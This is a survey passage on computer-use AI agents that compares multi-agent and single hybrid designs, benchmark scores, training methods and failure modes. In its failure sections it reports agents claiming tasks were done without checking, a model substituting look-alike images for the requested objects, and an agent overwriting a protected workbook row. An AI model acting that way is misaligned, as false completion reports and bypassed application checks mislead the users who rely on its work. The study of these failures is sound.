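*OS-Symphony* (2026) describes an orchestrator with separate agents for the GUI, coding, web search and memory. In Agent S3, by contrast, the GUI agent decides at each step whether to click or to call a coding worker (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, 2025).

| System | Which agent chooses? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| CoAct-1 | An orchestrator that can't act on the machine | Try the programmer first for any change to a file |
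| StateAct | A main agent that writes code | Call the GUI worker only for irreducibly visual sub-tasks |
| OS-Symphony | An orchestrator | Use the GUI agent for direct work in the interface, including simple file operations and visual checks |
| Agent S3 | A GUI agent | Call the coding worker when a script suits the step, as with bulk edits and file conversions |

For the expense report, CoAct-1 would give the spreadsheet to the programmer and the form to the GUI operator. StateAct would write the spreadsheet itself, use its web worker for the form, and might never look at the screen. Under OS-Symphony's rule, the GUI agent could save the five attachments through the interface, since that is a simple file operation. Agent S3 would start with the mail program on the screen and call its coding worker when it reached the figures.

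These rules lead to different mistakes. An orchestrator that prefers code may bypass the application's own checks, or leave an outdated window open that the next worker could misread. One that prefers the GUI may take many steps to do a job that a short script could do. If CoAct-1's programmer finds halfway through a task that it needs to see a dialog, it can only stop and report back.

Workers can all have the same tools. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026), a manager divides the task into a graph of sub-tasks that shows which ones depend on others. Identical GUI agents work on up to four sub-tasks in parallel, each in its own virtual machine. For a spreadsheet of five Hong Kong restaurants, for example, one worker filled in the sheet using the results of five lookups.

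*OS-Marathon* (2026) divides long repetitive jobs by phase. An orchestrator prepares the work, a set of solver agents repeats the central task, and a post-processor finishes the job. One benchmark run shows why this might help. GPT-5.4, working alone, processed only two of five files before moving on to the closing email. It then put the subject in the address field, attached nothing and never sent the message. Assigning a solver to each file would make skipped files less likely, but the system would still have to complete the email correctly.

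### What a summary can leave out

When work passes between agents, the next agent usually gets a report instead of the full record. In the expense task, CoAct-1's programmer might write a script that looks for the word "Total" in each PDF. The hotel bill contains the word twice, next to 412 euros for the stay and 380 euros after a discount, and the script takes the first amount. The log contains both amounts, but the summary is accurate and lists only five receipts read, five rows written and no errors. The orchestrator has no reason to ask about a discount, so it tells the GUI operator to enter 412.

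CoAct-1's summariser has rules that should reduce such losses, but they might not prevent this one. It must keep all error messages and, for long output, about ten lines from the start and ten from the end. The discount isn't an error, and it could easily appear in the middle of the output.

A report can also omit something that nobody needed at the time. Suppose the form requires the hotel's tax number. The programmer saw it earlier but didn't report it, and the harness has since wiped the programmer's memory, so the orchestrator has to send it back to the PDFs. This takes extra time but does little harm, because the orchestrator can see that the field is empty. The wrong hotel total is more dangerous because nothing looks incomplete.

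Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, describe this trade-off mathematically. They write the net benefit $G$ of passing on a report instead of the full record as

$$G = H(M \mid m) - \beta\,\Delta(m), \qquad \Delta(m) = I(M; Y \mid X) - I(m; Y \mid X).$$

$M$ is a worker's full record and $m$ is its report. The term $H(M \mid m)$ measures how much of the record the report leaves out, which counts as a benefit because the next worker has less to read. $Y$ is the result the next worker has to produce, and $X$ is the next worker's instructions. The two $I$ terms measure how much the record and the report each help to determine that result, so $\Delta(m)$ is the useful information the report has lost. A short report helps if $G$ is positive.

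In the expense task, the PDFs' fine print and the script's debugging output add to the first term, while the missing discount adds to $\Delta$. The weight $\beta$ is larger for stronger models, because a stronger model should be able to find what it needs in a long record and so gain less from a short one. These quantities are hard to measure for a real office task, so the formula is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for calculating it.

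It also implies that if each worker passes on its entire record, the reports don't make splitting a task better or worse. Yu and colleagues prove that such a system can reproduce the result of any single agent. They then tested real, shortened reports by comparing separate workers with a single agent that followed the same list of sub-tasks but kept everything in one context. The plan was the same in both cases, and only what the later stages could see differed.

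Across 18 comparisons on tasks such as shopping, office work and travel planning, separate workers did better when their reports kept nearly everything the next worker needed, especially with weaker models. When the reports left out relevant information, the advantage shrank or reversed, especially with stronger models. The strongest model tested was Qwen3.5-27B, which is well behind frontier models, and the tasks didn't involve operating a desktop from screenshots. Still, the results suggest that relying on short reports will become less worthwhile as models improve, unless the reports improve too.

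Developers have tried several ways to make the hand-off safer. Agent S3's coding worker returns a summary of what it did and a checklist for the GUI agent to inspect. Koh and colleagues give the manager recent screenshots and a list of changed files, and let it ask a worker for more detail before the worker shuts down. The manager can then pass the files to the next worker. In the expense task, the next worker would receive the PDFs along with the spreadsheet, but either it or the manager would still have to decide to reopen the hotel bill.

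A narrow report can also prevent an orchestrator from applying rules it knows. An orchestrator that knows the company doesn't pay for minibar drinks can't tell whether to deduct any if the report gives only the hotel's total. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) examines how dividing a bank's cases among agents degrades compliance with the bank's policy. In one of its designs, the orchestrator sees only the workers' written reports, not what they saw or did.

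### Code, fresh contexts or more agents?

Letting the agent write code raised scores by about ten points in CoAct-1 and about five in Agent S3, the two systems where this was tested against an otherwise similar design. The evidence on dividing the work is much less consistent.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that removing a manager could help. In Agent S2, the predecessor of Agent S3, a manager sets sub-goals and a worker carries them out. With GPT-5 as its model, Agent S2 completed 48.8% of the OSWorld tasks. With the manager removed and the worker planning for itself, it completed 57.9% and took 19 minutes per task instead of 39. Adding the coding worker then raised the score to 62.6%. The researchers argue that a modern model can keep a short plan in its own context, and that a manager's sub-goals may be out of date by the time the worker reaches them.

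This seems to contradict CoAct-1, where an orchestrator apparently added 19 points. A likely explanation is the difference in ability between orchestrator and worker. CoAct-1's orchestrator reasoned much better than the GUI model it directed, whereas GPT-5 gained little from instructions written by another copy of GPT-5.

Koh and colleagues' results support this explanation for short tasks. A single Qwen3.6-27B agent completed 43.8% of the OSWorld tasks. The system completed 44.9% with the same model as both manager and workers, and 48.5% with the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 as manager. In a smaller test of 36 tasks with a very small worker model, the worker alone completed 25.0%, while the system completed 33.3% or 58.3% depending on the manager.

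Coding tasks show a similar pattern. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026), a strong manager with a cheap worker solved 62% of 200 software problems, about the same as the strong model alone (60%). A weak manager with a weak worker solved 42%, slightly fewer than the weak worker alone. So a capable manager can make a cheap worker much more useful, but a manager no better than its worker mostly adds overhead.

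Long tasks with independent parts are an exception. On Odysseys, a set of 200 long web tasks, Koh and colleagues' single Qwen agent completed 8.5%. The team completed 32.0% with the same Qwen model as manager, and using Opus 4.6 as manager added only two points. The team had no coding worker, so code can't explain this gain. Fresh contexts probably helped, since no single agent had to carry a record of nearly three hours of browsing. But the team could also retry failed searches and change its plan as results came in, and the study doesn't separate these effects. In the test with the very small worker, the team completed 58.3% of tasks when the manager could revise its plan and 27.8% when it had to keep its first one.

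Wang and colleagues found a gain from separate roles on much shorter web tasks, again without code. Their 3-billion-parameter model completed 50.0% of tasks when it did everything at once and 60.9% when it took its four roles in turn. This result fits Yu and colleagues' finding that weaker models benefit most from shorter contexts, and it gives little reason to expect the same gain from a frontier model.

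Adding agents can be a drawback for strong models, as *CUAWright* found on OSWorld 2.0. Its basic version is a single agent that works through a terminal, and a fuller version adds agents to plan the work and check the result. With the added agents, the binary score fell from 25.7% to 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and from 27.6% to 24.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These differences are only two or three tasks, so they don't show that the extra agents did harm. But the median number of turns rose from 73 to 137 for GPT-5.5 and from 101 to 151 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no gain in score. The planner often wrote inaccurate success criteria, and the models already checked their own work without being told to.

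Two tasks show how the extra agents could help or hinder. In one, the agent had to record a tour of a dashboard as an animation. Working alone, it assembled seven screenshots in 32 steps and scored 0.95. In the team version, a critic pointed out that a set of screenshots wasn't a real recording, and the agent replaced it with a proper one. This version got full marks but took 129 steps. In the other task, the agent working alone edited six slides perfectly in 42 steps. With the team, the verifier kept returning inconclusive answers until the run reached its limit of 300 steps, and the agent never submitted its work.

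The way an agent divides the work also matters. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) includes a task where agents build a server for running AI models and earn a simulated income from it. Neither model tested chose to use subagents when they were optional. When the rules required at least five delegated tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32 per hour of chip time, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its subagents small patches to write and no access to the hardware, so the main agent still had to run every experiment. It completed 8 full tests, down from 21 when it worked alone.

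*When to Use Subagents* (2026) proposes looking at how the parts of a task depend on one another, and reports that subagents help when there are few dependencies and offer little advantage when there are many. Adding agents or layers of delegation didn't reliably help, which agrees with the StateAct results. By this rule, reading fifty receipts would suit several workers, because each receipt can be read without the others. Matching the receipts to bank charges, applying the company's limits and filling in the form all depend on the same facts, so one agent should probably do all three.

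A single agent has since reached a score similar to StateAct's. The single-agent version of CUAWright, using GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 27.6% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks it attempted at $4.40 per task, compared with StateAct's 26.9% at $7.80. The comparison is rough because CUAWright used a different model and was not tested on three of the 108 tasks. Its one agent had access to code, the screen and the full record of its own work.

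## Can one agent hold both tools instead?

An agent with both the screen and a shell doesn't need a report from another agent. The same agent reads the hotel bill and fills in the expense form, so the discount can't be lost in another agent's summary. But many models handle the combination badly. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HybridCUA*, gave a shell to four agents that had been working through the GUI, and all four then scored lower on OSWorld, by 2.5 to 11.5 points. One of them, EvoCUA-32B, used the shell for only 0.15% of its steps.

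Some developers have responded by redesigning the tools so that existing models make fewer mistakes with them. Others train models on work that mixes clicks and commands.

### Three channels in one context

Hybrid Computer Use, which Microsoft Research presented in October 2026, is a set of tools, not a new model. Wang and colleagues attach it to an existing coding agent, such as Codex or Claude Code, that can already run commands and edit files. One tool works through the desktop's accessibility tree, and the other takes screenshots and sends mouse and keyboard input. The agent's coding tools and both desktop tools act on the same desktop and return results to the same context. The model decides which to use, with no planner or worker between it and the machine.

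A few pages of written instructions help the model choose a tool. For example, the agent should edit a closed file with code but edit an open document through its application, because the application keeps its own copy and will overwrite changes made elsewhere. It should use websites through the open browser session, since the user's login exists only there. For the expense report, the agent would read the PDFs with a script and fill in the web form through the accessibility tree, using screenshots for anything the tree leaves out.

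Accessibility trees can be long. For one window of Obsidian, a note-taking program, the raw tree took up 30,526 tokens, about as many as 20 screenshots. Hybrid Computer Use cut this to 1,237 tokens by removing empty containers and repeated text. Each control in the shortened tree has a reference such as r12, and the agent can search for controls that were left out.

### Several actions in one call

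Suppose the agent has read the expense page and knows the references of its fields. It can then send a single accessibility call with these steps:

1. Type the total into the "Amount" box (r12).
2. Click "Attach receipt" (r15).
3. Wait until a window titled "Open" appears.
4. Type the path of the PDF and press Enter.
5. Wait until the "Open" window closes.

A wait step pauses the batch until the expected state appears. If that takes too long, it stops the batch and reports how far the agent got. Without the wait in step 3, if the dialog opened slowly, the agent could type a file path into whatever box was active. An ordinary batch of clicks has no such check between actions.

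After the batch, the tool reports what changed instead of sending the whole tree again. The report lists each target's altered properties, such as a checkbox that went from unticked to ticked. It also lists any windows that opened, closed or became active, and other differences between the old and new trees. If this is enough to choose the next action, the agent can continue without looking at the screen again.

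The report distinguishes between sending an input and achieving its effect. In one recorded task, the agent typed the name of a vaccine into a search box on a booking page. The report showed the new text but included a warning that the tool had not verified that the text reached the intended box, so the agent searched the page for the name before continuing. In another task, the agent typed a value into a GIMP dialog, but the accessibility tree didn't show it. The agent took a screenshot, saw the value, and pressed OK using the reference it already had.

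Wang and colleagues compare their design, Hybrid Computer Use, with CUA Driver, an open-source interface that also offers code, the accessibility tree and the GUI. CUA Driver tries to act in the background so that a person can keep using the desktop. By default, it returns the accessibility tree and a screenshot, and leaves verification to a separate call. Hybrid Computer Use prioritizes completing the action, even if that means bringing a window to the front. The researchers allowed foreground input in both systems, so their tests don't measure the benefit of working in the background.

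### Refusing to act on old information

An agent that uses several channels on one desktop may act on outdated information about the interface more often than a pure clicking agent does. A command or an accessibility action can open a dialog over the place where the agent was about to click. A click can also make an application rebuild its controls, so a reference the agent saved earlier no longer points to anything.

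Hybrid Computer Use checks for both problems immediately before it sends any input. For an accessibility action, it looks up the reference among the current controls. If the control is missing, ambiguous or replaced, the tool rejects the action rather than substituting another control with the same name. For example, if the expense page rebuilds its fields when the agent changes the currency, the old reference for "Amount" fails, and the agent has to read the page again before it can type the total.

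Before a click at coordinates, the tool compares the current layout with the layout in the last screenshot. It checks the desktop size, the visible windows and their stacking order, the active window, and the window layout at the target point. If anything differs, the tool blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. In a recorded LibreOffice Writer task, it rejected a batch this way, and the agent worked out new coordinates and completed seven actions.

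The layout check covers windows, so it could presumably miss a late-loading banner that pushes the Submit button down within a browser page. Neither guard checks whether the agent chose the right control or number. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version without them, so how much the guards help is unknown. In three runs of the older OSWorld tasks with GPT-5.4, only 88 of 10,783 desktop calls failed because their information was out of date, but a single misdirected click can matter a great deal if it submits a form.

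### What the new tools gained

On the August release of OSWorld 2.0, Hybrid Computer Use with GPT-6 Astra had a partial score of 72.37% and a binary score of 32.4%. The same model in the same harness scored 68.82% and 31.5% with CUA Driver. The difference in binary scores is one task out of 108. Both cost about $10 per task, but Hybrid Computer Use made 30% fewer tool calls and took 38 minutes per task instead of 48.

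CUA Driver has the same three channels, so this comparison measures the design of the tools, not whether a hybrid agent beats a clicking agent. OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in an ordinary computer-use loop, practically the same as with Hybrid Computer Use, but it used only the tasks that run offline.

With Claude Opus 5, Hybrid Computer Use reached a binary score of 35.19% and a partial score of 72.06%, at $22.67 per task. Wang and colleagues compare this with the official leaderboard's 31.43% and 68.31%, at $28.43 per task. The gain of almost four points in finished tasks is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about six points if we treat the runs as independent. The gain also depends on the baseline, because the leaderboard has a higher entry for Opus 5 (44.33%), which is nine points above Hybrid Computer Use.

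The evidence is better for the shorter tasks in the older benchmark, which Wang and colleagues call OSWorld 1.0. They removed one component of the tools at a time and ran GPT-5.4 on 361 tasks three times with each version.

| Version, all with GPT-5.4 | Score | Steps per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hybrid Computer Use | 65.59% | 28.6 | 351 |
| No GUI channel | 66.08% | 32.2 | 352 |
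| No accessibility channel | 62.79% | 33.3 | 402 |
| No written instructions | 64.00% | 33.5 | 386 |
| CUA Driver | 62.30% | 40.7 | 501 |

Removing the accessibility channel leaves a familiar hybrid agent with a shell and screenshots. The full version beat it in all three runs, by 2.4 to 3.4 points. The version without the GUI channel has the highest average, but its scores ranged from 64.70% to 67.92%, so its half-point lead is well within the noise. This version could still interact with applications through their accessibility trees, and it may still have seen the screen, because the accessibility tool can return a screenshot on request. The result suggests that clicking at coordinates added little on these tasks, though it may matter more in programs that draw their own content and expose few controls.

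The written instructions reduced the share of the model's desktop calls that the tools rejected as malformed from 17.37% to 1.36%. Some earlier failures of agents with a newly added tool may therefore be mistakes with an unfamiliar format rather than poor judgement about when to click.

A later version of Hybrid Computer Use scored 70.13% on these tasks. It also beat CUA Driver on 111 Windows tasks (80.86% to 71.89%) and completed 25 of 28 Mac tasks, compared with CUA Driver's 24. On WeaveBench, it averaged 53.25%, compared with 46.37% for CUA Driver and 43.84% for the benchmark's own OpenClaw set-up. Its lead over OpenClaw almost disappears if we count only tasks with a score of at least 0.8 (24 to 23). On all three benchmarks, it cost about half as much as CUA Driver with the same model.

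### The same tools, used differently

Wang and colleagues also gave the tools to models from four companies.

| Model | Score with CUA Driver | Score with Hybrid Computer Use | Desktop calls through the accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.30% | 65.59% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 67.90% | 74.71% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.67% | 67.57% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.68% | 71.62% | 6% |

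Claude Opus 5.5 sent the other 94% of its desktop calls through the GUI. It instead saved model turns by putting two or more actions into 58% of the calls in which it acted, compared with 11% to 21% for the other models. Claude switched channels after only 1 of 55 failed desktop calls, while GPT-5.4 switched after 69 of 186. Anthropic's computer use tool works with screenshots and coordinates, so Claude's training may explain why it stayed with the GUI.

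The names of the actions can also affect scores. When the researchers replaced OpenAI-style mouse and keyboard actions with Anthropic-style ones, GPT-5.4's score fell by 2.0 points and Claude's rose by 0.8. The differences are small, but a company that changes models may need to change its tools too.

On about 30% of the tasks where they used the GUI tool, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok used it only for screenshots and operated the controls through the accessibility tree. An orchestrator that assigns each sub-task to either a programmer or a GUI operator can't easily separate viewing the screen from operating the controls in this way.

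Most of Gemini's large gain came from the 148 tasks on which it had reached the 100-step limit with CUA Driver. More efficient tools let it finish within the limit, so a higher limit would probably have reduced the gap.

### Training a model to choose

UltraCUA and ComputerRL, both from 2025, were early attempts to train one model on both GUI and programmatic actions. The programmatic actions were functions that developers had prepared for particular applications. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter UltraCUA model scored 43.7% on OSWorld, and ComputerRL's 9-billion-parameter model scored 48.9%. Newer projects mostly use a general shell, which comes with the operating system and doesn't need a new set of functions for every program.

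In *OS-Helix*, a single model chooses between GUI and code actions at each step. The available actions are much like CoAct-1's, but they aren't divided between workers. The OS-Helix team trained an open Qwen model on about 31,000 samples from successful runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had used both the screen and a shell. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on live desktops.

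That second stage made the model worse at first. Its share of code actions rose from 27.9% to 40.0%, and its success rate fell from 62.75% to 60.47%. The team traced the problem to the length of the actions. When the algorithm updates the model, it computes the ratio of the new version's probability of producing each recorded token to the old version's. The logarithm of this ratio for token $t$ is $\delta_t$. The standard method, GSPO, averages $\delta_t$ over all the tokens in a training sample, so if a sample contains a 20-token click and a 180-token script, the script gets 90% of the weight.

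The team's alternative averages within each action first. With $K$ actions, where $a_k$ is the set of tokens in action $k$, the ratio for the whole sample becomes

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|a_k|}\sum_{t \in a_k}\delta_t\right).$$

When clicks and scripts were counted equally, the model's success rate rose to 66.44% and its share of code actions stayed at 26.1%.

Chen and colleagues directly reward their agent, HybridCUA, for how it chooses between clicks and commands. Its training data includes about 5,000 demonstrations, some with only clicks, some with only commands and some that combine the two. To make part of the combined set, they took recordings in which an agent typed commands into a terminal window, replaced the keystrokes with direct commands, and kept the runs that still succeeded on replay. Training on all three kinds of demonstration gave 46.0% on OSWorld,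 compared with 41.0% for the combined set alone and 31.7% for commands alone.

For reinforcement learning, they prepared 3,000 tasks and labelled each by whether commands gave a clear advantage, based on 16 attempts with the GUI, 16 with commands and 16 with both. A successful run receives a reward of 1, plus 0.1 if its use of commands matches the label. Commands that fail in the shell receive a separate penalty. The 0.1 bonus shortened the runs but had little effect on accuracy. Without the penalty, 16.5% of commands failed, compared with 11.5% with it.

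Shi and colleagues focus on generating enough training data. In CUA-Universe, a coding agent installs an application in a virtual machine and finds or writes commands for it. Other agents explore the application, combine its operations into tasks, and check that the tasks are possible. When the system steered one model towards clicking or code, whichever suited each operation better, 51% of the model's runs were good enough to keep as training data, compared with 44% without steering. The final dataset has 4,923 runs across 16 applications.

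The three projects report very different benefits from having both channels.

| System | Base model, GUI only | Base model, both | Trained model, GUI only | Trained model, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Helix, 27B | 46.6% | 46.5% | 52.1% (code switched off) | 62.8% |
| HybridCUA, 9B | 38.8% | 18.4% | 50.4% (trained for the GUI) | 53.6% |
| CUA-Universe, 9B | 21.7% | 24.6% | 23.4% (commands switched off) | 40.2% |

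The OS-Helix row shows the model before reinforcement learning. The CUA-Universe row covers 244 OSWorld tasks and excludes operating-system tasks and tasks that involve several applications.

CUA-Universe's gain of 16.8 points is the difference between the last two columns. It was measured by taking the commands away from a model that had learned to rely on them, which probably exaggerates their value. HybridCUA has a fairer control, a model trained for the GUI from the start on the same practice tasks, and the gain over that model is 3.2 points. OS-Helix includes a similar test with 10,000 samples, in which mixed demonstrations beat GUI-only ones by 3.1 points when both models could use code afterwards. About three points is a more realistic estimate of what mixed training adds for these small models. Most of the improvement over the base models came from general practice with computer tasks.

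The reduction in steps is larger. HybridCUA averaged 14.0 steps per task, compared with 22.1 for the model trained only for the GUI. Shi and colleagues report 57% fewer steps, which matches the figure for tasks their model solved both with and without commands. Across all 244 tasks, the average fell by 28%, from 39.6 steps to 28.6.

Both 9-billion-parameter systems started from Qwen3.5-9B, but the table shows very different scores for that base model in the two projects. Adding a shell halved its score in one, while adding commands slightly improved it in the other. The projects used different tasks, step limits and tools. Shi and colleagues supplied a list of commands for each application, while HybridCUA expressed every action, including clicks, as a shell command. The format affects the score. When Chen and colleagues trained two versions on the same demonstrations, the one with separate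 tools for clicks and commands scored 38.8%, and the one that expressed every action as a shell command scored 46.0%.

Stronger models gain less from a new channel in this kind of test. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, adding commands raised GPT-5.5's score only from 66.8% to 68.0% and increased its average number of steps. On another set of 160 tasks, designed to need both the screen and commands, GPT-5.5 got the highest score even though it used commands for every recorded action. Some of those tasks may therefore need the screen less than intended.

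### Hands and eyes

The model in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* uses both GUI and command-line actions. On OSWorld-Verified, 40.7% of its actions were command-line actions, and it completed 79.5% of the tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, the command-line share was 55.1%. It fully completed 13.9% of those tasks, slightly more than GPT-5.5's 13.0%, but its partial score was much lower (40.0% versus 49.5%). The report compares the model with other companies' models but not with a GUI-only version of itself, so these scores don't show how much the commands contributed.

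In contrast to the drift towards code in OS-Helix, reinforcement learning made this model use the GUI somewhat more, especially to check its own work. The share of runs in which it changed something with a command and then inspected the result on the screen rose from 40.2% to 52.4%.

One of its examples resembles the employee's expense report. Before this training, the model extracted the text of a receipt with a script, treated a cash withdrawal as income, and reported the task as finished. After the training, it opened the image of the receipt, recorded the amount as an expense, and read the spreadsheet back to check it.

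In another task, the agent had to score at least 100 points in a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti. The game moves too fast for a model that needs a new screenshot before every key press, so the agent wrote a program that watched the screen and pressed the jump key. The agent looked at each failed attempt and revised the program. When the game switched from day to night, the obstacles changed from dark to light, and the agent rewrote the part that detected them. It eventually scored 156. Separate workers could have done this too, but the programmer would have needed a detailed description of every failed jump.

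### One context or separate workers?

A single agent has to keep everything it sees in its own context. With GPT-6 Astra, Hybrid Computer Use processed 6.9 million input tokens per OSWorld 2.0 task over 85 steps, an average of about 81,000 tokens per step. StateAct's workers keep their screenshots and failed attempts out of the main agent's context. Compact accessibility views reduce the amount a single agent has to keep in context but don't eliminate it.

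A single agent can also lose information, because the shortened tree and the report of changes leave things out, much as a worker's summary does. But the agent that looks for the information is also the one that will use it. If the expense form requires the hotel's tax number, the agent can search its own record or reopen the PDF without working out which worker might have seen the number. It can still overlook a discount that it had no reason to look for.

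Most of the evidence on cost favours a single agent, though little of it comes from desktop work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests a single terminal agent on business software against a planner and executor that use the same model and tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair scored 6.8 points higher on ERPNext, where tasks often involve several linked records, but slightly lower on another platform. The single agent was consistently cheaper for the results it achieved. The paper concludes that the planner mainly makes up for a model's weakness in reasoning about complex tasks, so its advantage shouldn't be expected to grow as models improve.

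*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, advises developers to keep to one agent until they can identify a phase of broad exploration where separate contexts clearly help. It cites a warning that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. A chat is a much lighter job than an agent's task, so this doesn't mean that workers use 15 times as many tokens as a single agent. On the desktop, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cut the number of model calls per task from 74 to 35 when they removed the manager from Agent S2 and added a coding worker.

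Separate workers let the developer choose a different model for each job, as in CoAct-1. A single agent has to use the same model for everything, including routine clicks that a smaller model could handle. Cheaper workers are a risk, though. StateAct performed much worse with a weaker GUI worker.

The published scores don't allow a clean ranking of the two designs.

| System | Design | Model | OSWorld 2.0 release | Binary score | Partial score | Cost per task |
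|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateAct | Main agent with workers | Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 26.9% | 61.6% | $7.80 |
| Hybrid Computer Use | One agent | GPT-6 Astra | August | 32.4% | 72.4% | $10.03 |
| Hybrid Computer Use | One agent | Claude Opus 5 | August | 35.2% | 72.1% | $22.67 |

Hybrid Computer Use has the higher scores, but it also uses newer models and a revised set of tasks. Each system's improvement over its own model's screenshot baseline is a slightly better comparison. StateAct added 6.3 points to Opus 4.8's binary score, and Hybrid Computer Use added 3.8 to the lower of Opus 5's two leaderboard scores. Both gains could be due to chance, so this comparison doesn't show which system is better either.

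The closest to a direct test is the StateAct ablation by Yang and colleagues, in which Opus 4.8 lost ten points of partial score when the main agent held the GUI tool itself. But that agent had an ordinary screenshot tool, without the compact views, wait steps and guards of Hybrid Computer Use. It also kept StateAct's other workers, so it was not a true single agent. Wang and colleagues switched off sub-agents in all their runs, so their results include no comparison with workers.

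## How do the two kinds of agent fail?

Agents that click mostly fail partway through a procedure, while agents that rely on ready-made commands mostly fail because a command is missing. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their 440-task comparison. They randomly sampled 80 failed GUI runs from GPT-5.4 and 80 failed command-line runs from GPT-5.5, then assigned each run one main cause.

### Clicking and commands fail at different points

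In 61.3% of the GUI failures, the agent couldn't carry out the workflow. It did steps in the wrong order, missed a confirmation or stopped too early. In one such task, the agent had to wait for the library to load in Zotero, a reference manager, then find the right entry and attach a PDF to it.

In the other 38.7%, the agent couldn't find the right control. One agent had to blur the user's background in Zoom and turn on hardware acceleration for it, but when the run ended, the saved settings still had virtual backgrounds switched off.

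Some GUI agents also declared success without checking. In Audacity, one agent created three labels at the right times, went through an export dialog and reported that it was done, but the text file it was supposed to export didn't exist. Zhou and colleagues counted each such failure under whichever of the two main causes occurred with it, so the percentages don't show how often agents skipped a check.

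Of the command-line failures, 93.8% came from commands that were missing or didn't work as described. In one task, the agent had to change the labels of four objects in a FreeCAD file. The command set was written for its own file format and crashed on the FreeCAD file. The agent found no other command to use and reported the task as infeasible. These agents couldn't write their own scripts, so the 93.8% is weak evidence about code in general.

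The remaining command-line failures are more relevant to agents that write code. An application's GUI fills in many details that the user never mentions, and a script has to reconstruct them. In another FreeCAD task, the agent had to add a sphere with a 15 mm radius and the label "Planet". When a person adds a sphere from the menu, FreeCAD gives it the internal name "Sphere", which stays the same when the label changes. The command-line agent used "Planet" as the internal name too. The checking script looked for an object named "Sphere" and didn't find one, so the agent failed every check on the sphere. Many users would never notice the difference, but another script that refers to the object as "Sphere" would break.

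An agent that writes code may also guess wrongly where an application stores a setting. When one agent had to change Audacity's default sample format, it chose an entry called "DefaultProjectSampleFormatChoice". Audacity stores the value under "Quality/DefaultSampleFormat", which the agent left unchanged. In the GUI, the agent would only have needed to find the menu labelled "Default Sample Format".

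### How long tasks go wrong

Most of those tasks are short. *OSWORLD 2.0* finds that on longer workflows, agents carry out individual actions well but lose track of the overall task. These agents could use both the screen and a terminal, so they rarely failed for lack of a command.

The benchmark's expense claim shows how an agent can do most of a job correctly and still not finish it. In one run of 493 steps, the agent consulted all the sources it needed and submitted a claim with five expense lines. It had to pick out the right figure from a receipt that listed a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99. The run scored 0.76 because the location for a daily allowance was wrong and some images were missing from the attachments. The portal accepted the claim anyway, so the employee would have had no immediate sign of a problem.

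Agents also dropped requirements from the original instruction, such as a file format or a naming rule. They missed messages that arrived while they were working. When information was missing, they often guessed or carried on without it. In one task, a visa application required proof of $18,000, but the applicant's bank certificate showed only $12,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall and asked the user for a new certificate, while weaker models submitted incomplete applications.

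The team also labelled each five-step stretch of a run by activity to see how agents spent their effort. Agents spent more effort on reading the screen (15.5%), working out how tools behave (13.8%) and extracting information (12.8%) than on carrying out actions (10.1%) or checking results (9.8%). Recovery and repair together took less than 7% of the effort for every model. The team argues that more monitoring and self-repair would bring large gains, but the low percentage alone doesn't prove this, because an agent can't repair an error it hasn't noticed.

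### A pop-up, a workbook and a bracket

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to book a suite at a Paris hotel while an advertisement drifts across the page and covers the results. The agent takes a screenshot and works out the coordinates of the Close button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Longer thinking makes this worse by adding to the delay. A person would close the ad without much thought, which helps explain why tasks that are short for people aren't always easy for agents. Agents had an average partial score above 0.7 on only 11.1% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour.

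Opus 4.7 did get past the moving pop-up and reach the checkout. Code can sometimes remove the delay. GPT-5.5 passed the dinosaur game by running a script inside the page, much as Qwen-UI-Agent did with its own program.

The second task is to fill in a purchase-order workbook according to a manager's rules. While the agent is working, new messages change those rules by granting an exception for a camera, raising the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and naming a different supplier. GPT-5.5, which relied more on code, edited the workbook's underlying XML and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below. Opus 4.7, which relied more on the visible interface, kept the workbook intact but missed an approval for a Salesforce purchase. MiniMax M3 made both mistakes. Editing through the application might have prevented the overwritten row, but it wouldn't have helped with the missed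 message.

In the third task, the agent has to rebuild a metal bracket in FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. Over 202 steps, it read the dimensions, wrote a Python script, compared the result with a reference picture and revised the script twice. The finished part looked plausible but scored 0.35. Most of the holes and the overall size were right, but the diameter of the main cylinder and the U-shaped slots were wrong, even though the agent had used both code and the screen. An error of a few millimetres is hard to see in a picture. A script can measure the part precisely, but it needs the correct dimensions to compare against.

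GPT-5.5 sometimes replaced the requested object with something that only looked like it. In a presentation task, it watched a tutorial about an animated transition and identified the techniques, but then produced rendered images instead of the editable objects the tutorial called for. Opus 4.7 spent a long time in the presentation program on the same task and also produced approximate pictures.

### Does switching between styles cause failure?

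*OSWORLD 2.0* reports that agents that wavered between code and the GUI scored zero more often, and calls this wavering a failure mode in itself. In the paper's main text, MiniMax M3 had the highest rate of this "churn" among four models, at 24% of runs, and scored zero on 45% of tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had steadier styles, scored zero on 19% and 31%.

The detailed tables in the paper's appendix give different figures, and the pattern is weaker there.

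| Model | Runs dominated by churn | Tasks with a zero score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
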